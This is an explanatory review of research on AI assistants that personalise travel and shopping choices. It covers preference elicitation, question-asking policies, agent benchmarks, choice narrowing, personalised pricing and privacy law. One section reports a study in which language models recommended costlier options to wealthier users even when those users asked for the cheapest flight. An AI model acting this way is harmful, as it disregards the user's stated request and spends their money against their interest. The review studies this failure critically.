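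People whose choices violate expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational risk-taking, gained most when the agent was given their choices instead of their instructions. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The theory rules out this reversal because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Many people make such reversals, which the economist Maurice Allais drew attention to in 1953. The two agents did about equally well for participants who showed no reversals. Each additional reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent given instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent given choices. A preference that depends on whether a prize is certain takes more words to describe, and few people would think to describe it.

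### Whether people know which method suits them

The choices worked better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Before seeing any results, participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those without a tie, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly more than chance. Most participants had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two.

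There may have been little for people to know about themselves here, although the result looks like poor self-knowledge. The two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three of each person's 13, and those three decided which agent counted as better. If one agent had the same slight edge for everybody and the rest was luck, that agent would come out better for roughly 47% of people and the other for 31%, with 22% tied, which is close to what the researchers found. The link with Allais-type reversals suggests that some of the differences between people are real, but it would take a longer test to tell how many.

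In a related negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), the 243 participants preferred an AI that gave them advice, even though groups earned most when members could delegate to an AI.

An assistant will often have both a user's past choices and their instructions, and these will sometimes favour different bookings. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of the conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A user who writes "keep it cheap" after a year of expensive bookings could therefore get a different hotel depending on which company's model handles the request. Neither following the instructions nor following the past choices is always right, because the user's circumstances may have changed, or they may only be writing what people say when they start planning a trip.

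### Different instructions for the same goal

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, tested whether people's results would converge if their assistants all ran on the same few models. Participants wrote instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used 2020 Toyota Camry and one to sell it, and these agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a sale at $19,000 was worth $3,000 to the buyer and $1,000 to the seller. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions, and they earned a larger bonus the more their agents gained.

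*Agentic Interactions* found that results varied at least as much when AI agents bargained from people's written instructions as when people bargained with each other directly. The content of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation. The writers' personal characteristics, including gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about the writers. Using better models made little difference.

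This counts against the simple prediction that shared models make everyone's outcomes alike. But it isn't evidence that the agents served different tastes, because Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same goal of making as much money as possible. People differed in how well they pursued that goal through an agent. The researchers call this skill "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. With a personal assistant, two users with identical exchange rates may therefore get different deals because one writes better instructions.

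People often misjudge which instructions will work. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones in an online negotiation contest in February 2025, though many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. An assistant that learned from people's choices would remove some of the advantage held by those who write good instructions, since picking a flight takes no writing skill, but those choices can't supply a bargaining strategy. The assistant could also reduce that advantage by asking the questions itself.

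### When a question is worth asking

Suppose again that the three flight users are equally likely and that the assistant will book flight B unless it learns more. That booking would leave the $10 user $60 worse off and the $120 user $80 worse off. Two reliable answers are together worth about $47, but the assistant can also value each question separately and stop after the first.

The assistant could first ask whether an hour is worth more than $93, the point at which C becomes better than B. One time in three the answer is yes, and switching to C saves $80. The question is therefore worth

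⅓ × $80 = $26.67

on average. If the answer is no, the assistant can ask whether an hour is worth more than $20. That saves the $10 user $60 by moving them to flight A, which adds another $20 when averaged over all three users. But the assistant would put this second question only to the two users who said no to the first, so each time it comes up it saves $30 on average.

The assistant should keep asking questions as long as the expected saving from the next one is greater than the bother of answering it. A user who would pay $5 to avoid a question should therefore be asked both questions, and one who would pay $35 should be asked neither. The safest questions ask about the switching points, such as $93. With only these three users, asking whether an hour is worth more than $50 would work as well, because only the $120 user would say yes to either question. But any users who valued an hour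 at $60 would also say yes to the $50 question, even though they should get B, like the $40 user.

The savings grow if the answer holds for later trips. In the Prague taxi data, most of the variation in the value of time came from lasting differences between riders, so an answer about one weekend flight is probably a fair guide to the next. The savings shrink if answers are unreliable, as the noisy choices between flights showed. A question in dollars per hour may be harder to answer well than "would you pay $280 more to arrive three hours sooner?", which tests the same thing.

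### What happens to users the assistant doesn't ask

The three types of user need not be equally common. Suppose that out of 20 travellers, 18 value an hour at $40, one at $10 and one at $120. The first question is then worth $4 on average and the second about $3. If answering a question bothers a user as much as losing $5, the best policy on average is to ask nothing and book B for everyone, which leaves the same two travellers worse off on every trip.

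Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this problem in a more general model. A user has n yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to include each of ten sights in an itinerary. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes. A member of one group starts with "yes" to everything and a member of the other with "no" to everything, and each preference then flips with a small probability p. The assistant knows how common the groups are but not which one its user belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

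U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. A question thus costs as much as a mistake.

With ten preferences, a flip probability of 10% and groups of equal size, an assistant that asks nothing gets five preferences wrong on average, for a utility of 5. One question usually reveals the user's group. The assistant then gets only 1.6 of the other nine preferences wrong on average, and utility rises to about 7.4. A second question would lower utility to about 6.6, since the first answer already provides most of the useful information.

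If one group makes up 90% of users, asking nothing and assuming that everyone belongs to the majority gives an average utility of 8.2, and any question reduces it. Majority users get nine of their ten preferences on average, while minority users get one. The assistant favours the majority even though nobody designed it to. The most likely guess about a preference that a user hasn't stated is what most people want, and the minority is too small for its losses to justify bothering everyone else with questions.

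Park and colleagues show that if a developer gives more weight to badly served users, the assistant should guess the preferences it hasn't asked about using a mixture of the two groups' tastes, much as flight B sits between A and C. As that weight increases, the best number of questions often rises at first but eventually falls to zero, because there is always some user whose every unasked preference the assistant gets wrong, and asking about everything uses up all the benefit.

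That last result depends on counting each question as equal to one mistake. The researchers also tried counting each question as 0.3 of a mistake, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The average user then did best with four questions. As the researchers gave more weight to inequality, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten.

The model assumes that everyone finds questions equally tiresome, that the assistant knows the distribution of tastes exactly and that all mistakes are equally bad. In travel, some mistakes are much worse than others, which favours asking about those. A booking assistant can also show alternatives without asking a question. Beside flight B, it could note that A costs $120 less but takes six hours longer, and that C costs $280 more but is three hours shorter. The 18 typical travellers can easily ignore the note, and the other two can act on it.

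### Preferences that appear during the task

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, includes both preferences that users already have and ones that change or emerge during the task. It sorts them into four kinds. Some are firm but unmentioned, like a shoe size, and others are flexible. Some can't be met, such as a colour that is out of stock, so the agent has to find out the user's second choice. Others arise only when the agent mentions something, as when a runner learns that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist and then wants them.

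Language models played the users in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. The table shows how fully the two agents that performed best overall met each kind of preference, where 1 is complete success.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
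| Impossible at first | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Emerging | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Flexible preferences score well partly because the agent gets some credit even when it misses them. Emerging preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, but in travel, impossible ones were at least as hard for most models. All five models met every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios. Meeting every preference is a strict standard for trips with about 11 each, and newer models have since replaced all five.

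The researchers tried telling the agents to decide before each step whether they were unsure about the user's wishes, but this didn't help. The stronger models behaved much as before, and the weakest, Llama 3.1, asked so many questions that its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. More questions wouldn't have uncovered an emerging preference anyway, since these simulated users revealed one only after the agent had brought up the relevant feature.

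*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies trade-offs that users recognise only when they see the options. A traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept 3.3 if meals cost under $30. Taken literally, the request excludes those restaurants, just as a $400 budget excluded flight B. The researchers built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks around such hidden trade-offs. Before planning, an agent could revise the request, using up to ten units of user feedback on questions or on showing plans.

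In 12% of travel tasks, a planner that took the original request literally found a plan the simulated user would accept. Adding the one correct trade-off raised this to 55%. Ignoring the user's conditions lowered it to 8%, so the original request still helped. Zhang and colleagues selected tasks in which the trade-off mattered, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how often a literal reading succeeds on ordinary requests.

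Fourteen current agent systems reached between 10% and 47%. Their revised requests allowed at most 32% of the acceptable plans, with plans weighted by how far they exceeded the user's minimum. Three-quarters of their actions were asking questions or checking plans on their own, and a tenth were showing the user a plan. The researchers then restricted one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to a single approach at a time.

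| Approach | Acceptable plans let in | Share of plans let in that were acceptable | Final plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| Ask about preferences | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| Check plans without the user | 23% | 7% | 19% |
| Show single plans outside the request | 44% | 14% | 35% |
| Show pairs that test a guessed trade-off | 29% | 15% | 26% |
| Correct trade-off added | 54% | 27% | 55% |

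Showing the user plans worked clearly better than asking questions, and most of the benefit came from the first few plans. Allowing more plans after that didn't help, because the user would reject too many of them. Showing plans is not a complete solution, since the same model did just as well, at 31–36%, when it was free to mix approaches. Recognising the trade-off was harder, and even agents told to test trade-offs ended with a meaningful one in only 28 of the 88 tasks.

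Judgements by real people give some support to the simulated users in this study. Twenty people judged a sample of the choices on behalf of a described traveller, and most of them agreed with the simulation in 11 of 12 scenarios and were evenly split in the other. But the simulated users' tastes never change, and the emerging preferences in *ACCORD* are also written in advance. Both benchmarks therefore assume that showing an option uncovers an existing preference, whereas with a real traveller it may help to create one. If someone sees C first and then finds B slow, an assistant that treats this as a preference they already had is overlooking the partial effect of the order in which it showed the options.

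### A field test with time and money

None of these experiments had people trade their own time for their own money. An inexpensive test could do so. At the end of a session, participants could make a series of choices, such as whether to leave at once with $15 or stay another 30 minutes for $30, with the amounts and the wait varied. They would know that one of their choices would be carried out. A travel version could give people credit for taxi rides and let them keep what they didn't spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* shows that real stakes are feasible with agents. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and turned their answers into instructions for their agents. Each employee had a $100 budget, and they actually exchanged the goods afterwards.

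The researchers would randomly assign participants to different ways of informing the assistant, such as a few past choices, a written instruction, an interview, two questions at the switching points, or reactions to options it shows them. As in the proposed hotel test, they would repeat some choices to check participants' consistency and measure mistakes by the money lost. They would also measure the time lost.

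An evaluation should also count the effort each method requires of participants. Researchers could time each method and offer participants a small payment to repeat it, which would measure the inconvenience in money. They should report losses separately for people with unusual exchange rates, because a method that asks nothing can look excellent on average even if it serves these people badly. To find out whether showing options changes what people want, researchers could randomly vary which flights or waits participants see first and compare the exchange rates in their later choices.

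Each participant would need to make many more than 13 test choices. At a match rate of about 75%, chance alone moves a score based on 13 choices by around 12 percentage points in either direction, and a score based on 100 choices by about four. With 100 choices per person, researchers could tell whether some people really are better served by writing instructions, and whether those people know it.

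## What following personal preferences can cost the user

An assistant could predict every user's choices well and still leave users worse off. A prediction score is calculated for each choice separately, so it doesn't measure the combined effect of hundreds of choices made by the same rule, or what a seller could do with the same predictions.

### Popular choices and narrow choices

An assistant with one objective for everyone tends to give everyone the same things. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested whether personalisation prevents this, and how it affects the variety of each person's choices. Their first study used about 110,000 decisions by 1,000 American Facebook users to follow a page. For each user, GPT-4o was given 50 pairs of pages the user had followed and chose one page from each pair. It did this both as a generic agent, with no information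 about the user, and as a personalised agent, with the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared both agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, then did the same for books and podcasts. GPT-5-mini picked the same number of titles for each person, either with no information about them or with a summary of their ChatGPT conversations. The table gives the agents' effects in standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

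| | Facebook, generic | Facebook, personalised | Catalogues, generic | Catalogues, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Random picks | Random picks | People's own picks | People's own picks |
| Unusualness of choices | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Psychological variety means how much the pages' followers differ in personality or, for the catalogues, how much the titles' descriptions differ in meaning.

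The generic agent pushed people towards popular choices, and the effect was very large in the second study. The personalised agent overcorrected, choosing less popular titles than people chose for themselves. Someone who loves obscure science fiction may also want to see the film everyone is talking about, and a summary of their interests can easily leave that out.

The personalised agent also narrowed people's range of topics, though only slightly in the second study. The narrowing was much worse when the agent worked from titles a person had already chosen and picked new ones one at a time, with topic variety falling well over one standard deviation below that of the person's own choices. When the agent picked all the titles at once from the same information, topic variety hardly changed. Generic agents also narrowed their selections when picking one title at a time, so personalisation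 isn't the only cause.

The Facebook comparison is weak evidence of harm. A random pick between two pages that someone already follows preserves the mix of their profile, but it isn't what they would have chosen. People might also have leaned towards popular or similar pages if asked for their favourites. The second study compares the agents' picks with people's real choices, but people browsed titles in rows sorted by genre, which may have encouraged them to take something from each row, while the agents got a plain list. The researchers also removed a person's chosen titles from the catalogue for the agents that worked from those titles, so these agents had to pick from what the person had passed over. Neither study measured whether people would have enjoyed the agents' picks.

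### Why the likeliest choice narrows a varied taste

Suppose someone watches dramas on 60% of evenings, comedies on 30% and documentaries on 10%. An assistant that knows nothing about a particular evening will be right most often if it picks a drama, so it picks one every night. Each pick is reasonable, but together they leave out the comedies and documentaries the user also likes.

Matz and colleagues measure the variety of topics with normalised entropy:

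H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

where p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the k categories. H is 0 if every choice falls in one category and 1 if the choices are spread evenly. This viewer's own evenings score 0.82 and the assistant's score 0.

The problem gets worse if the assistant treats its own picks as evidence of the viewer's taste. If the viewer chooses six dramas in ten evenings and the assistant then chooses ten in ten, dramas make up 16 of the 20 picks on record, and a 60% taste for drama looks like 80%. In the one-at-a-time version of the experiment, the researchers added each new pick to the record the agent worked from, which may partly explain why variety fell so far.

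One remedy is for the assistant to pick at random in proportion to the viewer's past choices, with a 60% chance of a drama, 30% of a comedy and 10% of a documentary. This preserves the mix over a month, but it matches what the viewer wants on a given evening only 46% of the time, compared with 60% for always picking a drama. The assistant could avoid much of that loss by listing six dramas, three comedies and a documentary each night and letting the viewer choose. Matz and colleagues suggest dials that let users set how much an agent explores, but they tested neither dials nor proportional sampling. Sampling from past choices also can't introduce anything new, so if an assistant has already narrowed what the viewer watches, sampling will keep it narrow.

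The same remedy would do harm for flights. In the earlier logit example, the traveller who values an hour at $40 picks A or C instead of B a third of the time. If those choices are mistakes, an assistant that copied the proportions would cost this traveller about $46 a trip on average. An assistant has to judge whether someone's varied choices reflect taste or mistakes before it reproduces them.

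### What a seller could do with the same profile

Using personal weights, the assistant chooses flight C for the traveller who values an hour at $120, because C is worth $80 more to them than B. An airline that knew this value of time could raise the price of C from $700 to almost $780 before the traveller switched to B, taking nearly the whole benefit of personalisation. Competition from another fast flight would limit the increase, but a seller can still use a record of how much someone values their time to work out what to charge them for saving it.

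Buchholz and colleagues used their estimates from the Prague taxi app to simulate the platform setting fares itself, instead of letting drivers bid and taking a 10% cut. They calculated the most profitable fares on the busiest route between 7 pm and midnight, with different amounts of information about the rider. Under uniform pricing, fares depend on drivers' costs but not on who is riding or how long the car takes to arrive. Riders' surplus is what their rides are worth to them minus what they pay.

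| | Drivers bid (actual system) | Uniform pricing | Menu priced by waiting time | Profile: waits only | Profile: waits and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.51 | $6.61 | $6.57 |
| Requests that lead to a ride | 62.6% | 47.1% | 47.8% | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| Platform's profit | $417,000 | $1,171,000 | $1,179,000 | $1,179,000 | $1,262,000 |
| Drivers' profit | $1,093,000 | $259,000 | $249,000 | $267,000 | $293,000 |
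| Riders' surplus | $1,109,000 | $739,000 | $751,000 | $739,000 | $722,000 |

Riders lose a third of their surplus when the platform takes over pricing, before it uses any personal data. Compared with uniform pricing, using a full profile lowers their surplus by only about another 2% on average, and 62.5% of riders are better off with it. Riders who react strongly to price and waiting get lower fares, and their surplus nearly triples, while those who react weakly to both pay more and lose half of theirs.

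A real pricing experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023) shows a similar pattern with larger losses. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) reports their estimates that personalised prices raised profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut consumer surplus by 23%, although more than 60% of customers paid less. Banning personalised prices would therefore raise prices for many people. The taxi results come from a simulation in which the platform knows each rider's weights and riders don't start refusing rides to look more sensitive to price.

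### Menus and profiles

A platform can profit from differences in how people value time without storing data on individuals. If cars that arrive sooner cost more, riders who hate waiting will choose them. In the taxi simulation, offering a menu of prices and waiting times captured about two-thirds of the profit gain from knowing each rider's sensitivity to waits, according to the paper's introduction, or about 95% according to its detailed results. Riders' surplus was slightly higher than under uniform pricing, but drivers earned a little less.

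That doesn't remove the incentive to build profiles. Knowing only how riders feel about waiting adds less than 1% to profit, but also knowing how they react to price brings the gain to almost 8%. The menu captures less than a tenth of that gain, because riders who care little about price don't reveal it by choosing a faster car.

An assistant could store less about the user by keeping their value of time and discarding information about how strongly they react to price in general. The value of time is enough to choose between two taxis, and it is less useful to a seller than the price information. But without the price information, the assistant would make worse choices between a taxi and the tram.

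### When the user's own assistant acts on wealth

A profile can raise what a user spends even if no seller sees it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models access to the profiles or inboxes of 32 invented users. The models recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or PhD programmes. Every user made the same requests, yet eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable results. Between Denver and Chicago, the flights recommended to wealthier users cost on average $198 more than those recommended to poorer users with Claude Opus 4.8, and $92 more with GPT-5.5.

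Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation", but it may be good service when the request is neutral. Wealthier travellers would probably pay more for a direct flight, and the study didn't measure what anyone preferred. The evidence of adversarial delegation is stronger when users asked for the cheapest flight. The most serious failure then came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthier users and $128 to poorer ones and rarely mentioned weighing anything other than price. The difference was only about $20 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

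Whether privacy settings helped depended on which data they hid. Hiding financial information reduced the differences in flight prices to $17 or less. Hiding employment, health or neighbourhood usually left them in place, and one such setting widened GPT-5.5's difference in insurance prices by 40%. On average, a model with no profile but access to the whole inbox still showed about a third of the original difference in flight prices. A user who hides their income but shares their email may therefore have hidden very little. Setting a maximum price in dollars brought the difference close to zero for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

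### Limits on what users may personalise

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, anticipated several of these drawbacks. They expected personalised models to need fewer instructions, respect a wider range of values and better serve people the defaults neglect, such as speakers of minority dialects. But they warned that users would do unpaid work by giving feedback, come to depend on the model and see fewer views that challenged their own. They also warned that companies would collect intimate data and sort people into categories they never agreed to. The benefits and risks are often connected, as when a model becomes easier to rely on too much because it is more useful.

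Kirk and colleagues didn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity, and later research has tested only some of them. The inbox experiments support Kirk and colleagues' concern about profiling. The evidence that personalisation narrows people's choices is more mixed. In PRISM-X, personal training improved chatbots only slightly over pooled training.

They also proposed three levels of control over personalisation, in which a lower level can't permit what a higher one forbids. The law sets the outer limit, so nobody may personalise a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide. Within the law, companies and developer communities set their own limits on uses that could harm society or that people disagree about. Users decide the rest, such as the style and complexity of answers.

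How users value their time seems to be their own business, but an assistant can harm other people by acting on that preference. Suppose a diner likes to decide late, so the assistant books tables at four restaurants and cancels three of them an hour before dinner. This may be legal, and it suits the diner, but the restaurants lose customers. Under the proposal, the assistant's maker would decide whether to allow it. Kirk and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do what doesn't harm others, which would count against the extra bookings. Their three levels specify who decides, but not how much harm is too much. They also acknowledge that companies may set limits for profit, and a company that earns a commission on each booking has little reason to forbid extra ones.

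### Who holds the profile

The three levels cover what a model may do for its user, but not who may see what it has learned. The assistant's maker will usually hold the user's profile, and some makers have ties to sellers. Lola, for example, has backing from Booking Holdings, which earns money when people book travel. That isn't evidence of misuse, but it means a promise not to share data with outside sellers might not be enough.

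An assistant can also reveal a user's profile through the way it behaves, even if nobody shares the profile itself. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a model shopped for headphones on behalf of six customers, from a student to an audiophile. The researchers wrote each customer's description to suggest a maximum price between $50 and $500 without stating it. Another model read the conversations with the seller and estimated those maximums, and was off by $48 on average. Removing jobs, hobbies and other personal details from the transcripts made little difference. The student's agent still hesitated over an extra $40, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications.

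When the shopping agent instead had only a secret budget in dollars, the estimates barely tracked it, averaging $111 for a $50 budget and $222 for a $500 one. However, the researchers assigned the maximum prices themselves, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every role. It may recognise its own stereotypes of students and audiophiles more easily than a seller would recognise real customers. Still, a dollar figure revealed less than a description and also reduced the tendency to recommend more expensive flights to wealthier users. Neither experiment tested a figure in dollars per hour.

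Alavi and Nozari propose having an intermediary turn the customer's description into a generic request, varying the description between sessions, or pooling customers' requests so that a seller can't link a conversation to one person. Each method gives up some personalisation, and Alavi and Nozari tested none of them. A simpler safeguard may be for an airline to show everyone the same prices, so that the assistant can rank the flights on the user's device and reveal only the final choice. If the traveller booked B, the airline could then infer that an hour is worth between $20 and $93 to them, assuming that only price and duration mattered. Repeated bookings with the same airline would narrow that range and weaken the protection.

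Xie considers a different safeguard, in which a seller's software proves what data it used and that it followed a promised pricing rule. Suppose the seller promises to charge a fifth less than a product's value, and the customer's assistant won't pay more than that. If the seller's software values the product at $500 and the assistant values it at $450, the software will charge $400 but the assistant will pay at most $360, so there is no sale. The proof can expose a seller who broke the promise, but it can't show which valuation is right. Xie's analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show how well such proofs would work in practice.

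US lawmakers have started to restrict personalised prices directly. New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July 2026 (ABC7 New York, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*, 2026). Seattle followed in October, and New York's City Council approved fines of up to $1,000 per violation in November, with exceptions for genuine discounts (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission's milder August proposal wouldn't ban the practice, but would require clear disclosure where customers don't expect personal data to affect prices (Baker McKenzie, *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing*, 2026). One of the commission's examples is a ride-hailing company that charges someone more because they have no rival apps on their phone (Greenberg Traurig, *FTC seeks public comment on proposed policy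 statement regarding personalized pricing*). In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, the Center for American Progress argues that disclosure isn't enough, and calls for limits on harmful uses of personal data and more control for consumers.

These rules target sellers who charge people different prices for the same product. They probably wouldn't cover an assistant that shows wealthier users more expensive flights, because each flight costs the same for everyone. Extending the rules to recommendations would be difficult, since a user who values their time highly may want those flights. A narrower rule could require an assistant to show the cheapest suitable option whenever the user asks for it, regardless of what it has inferred about their income.
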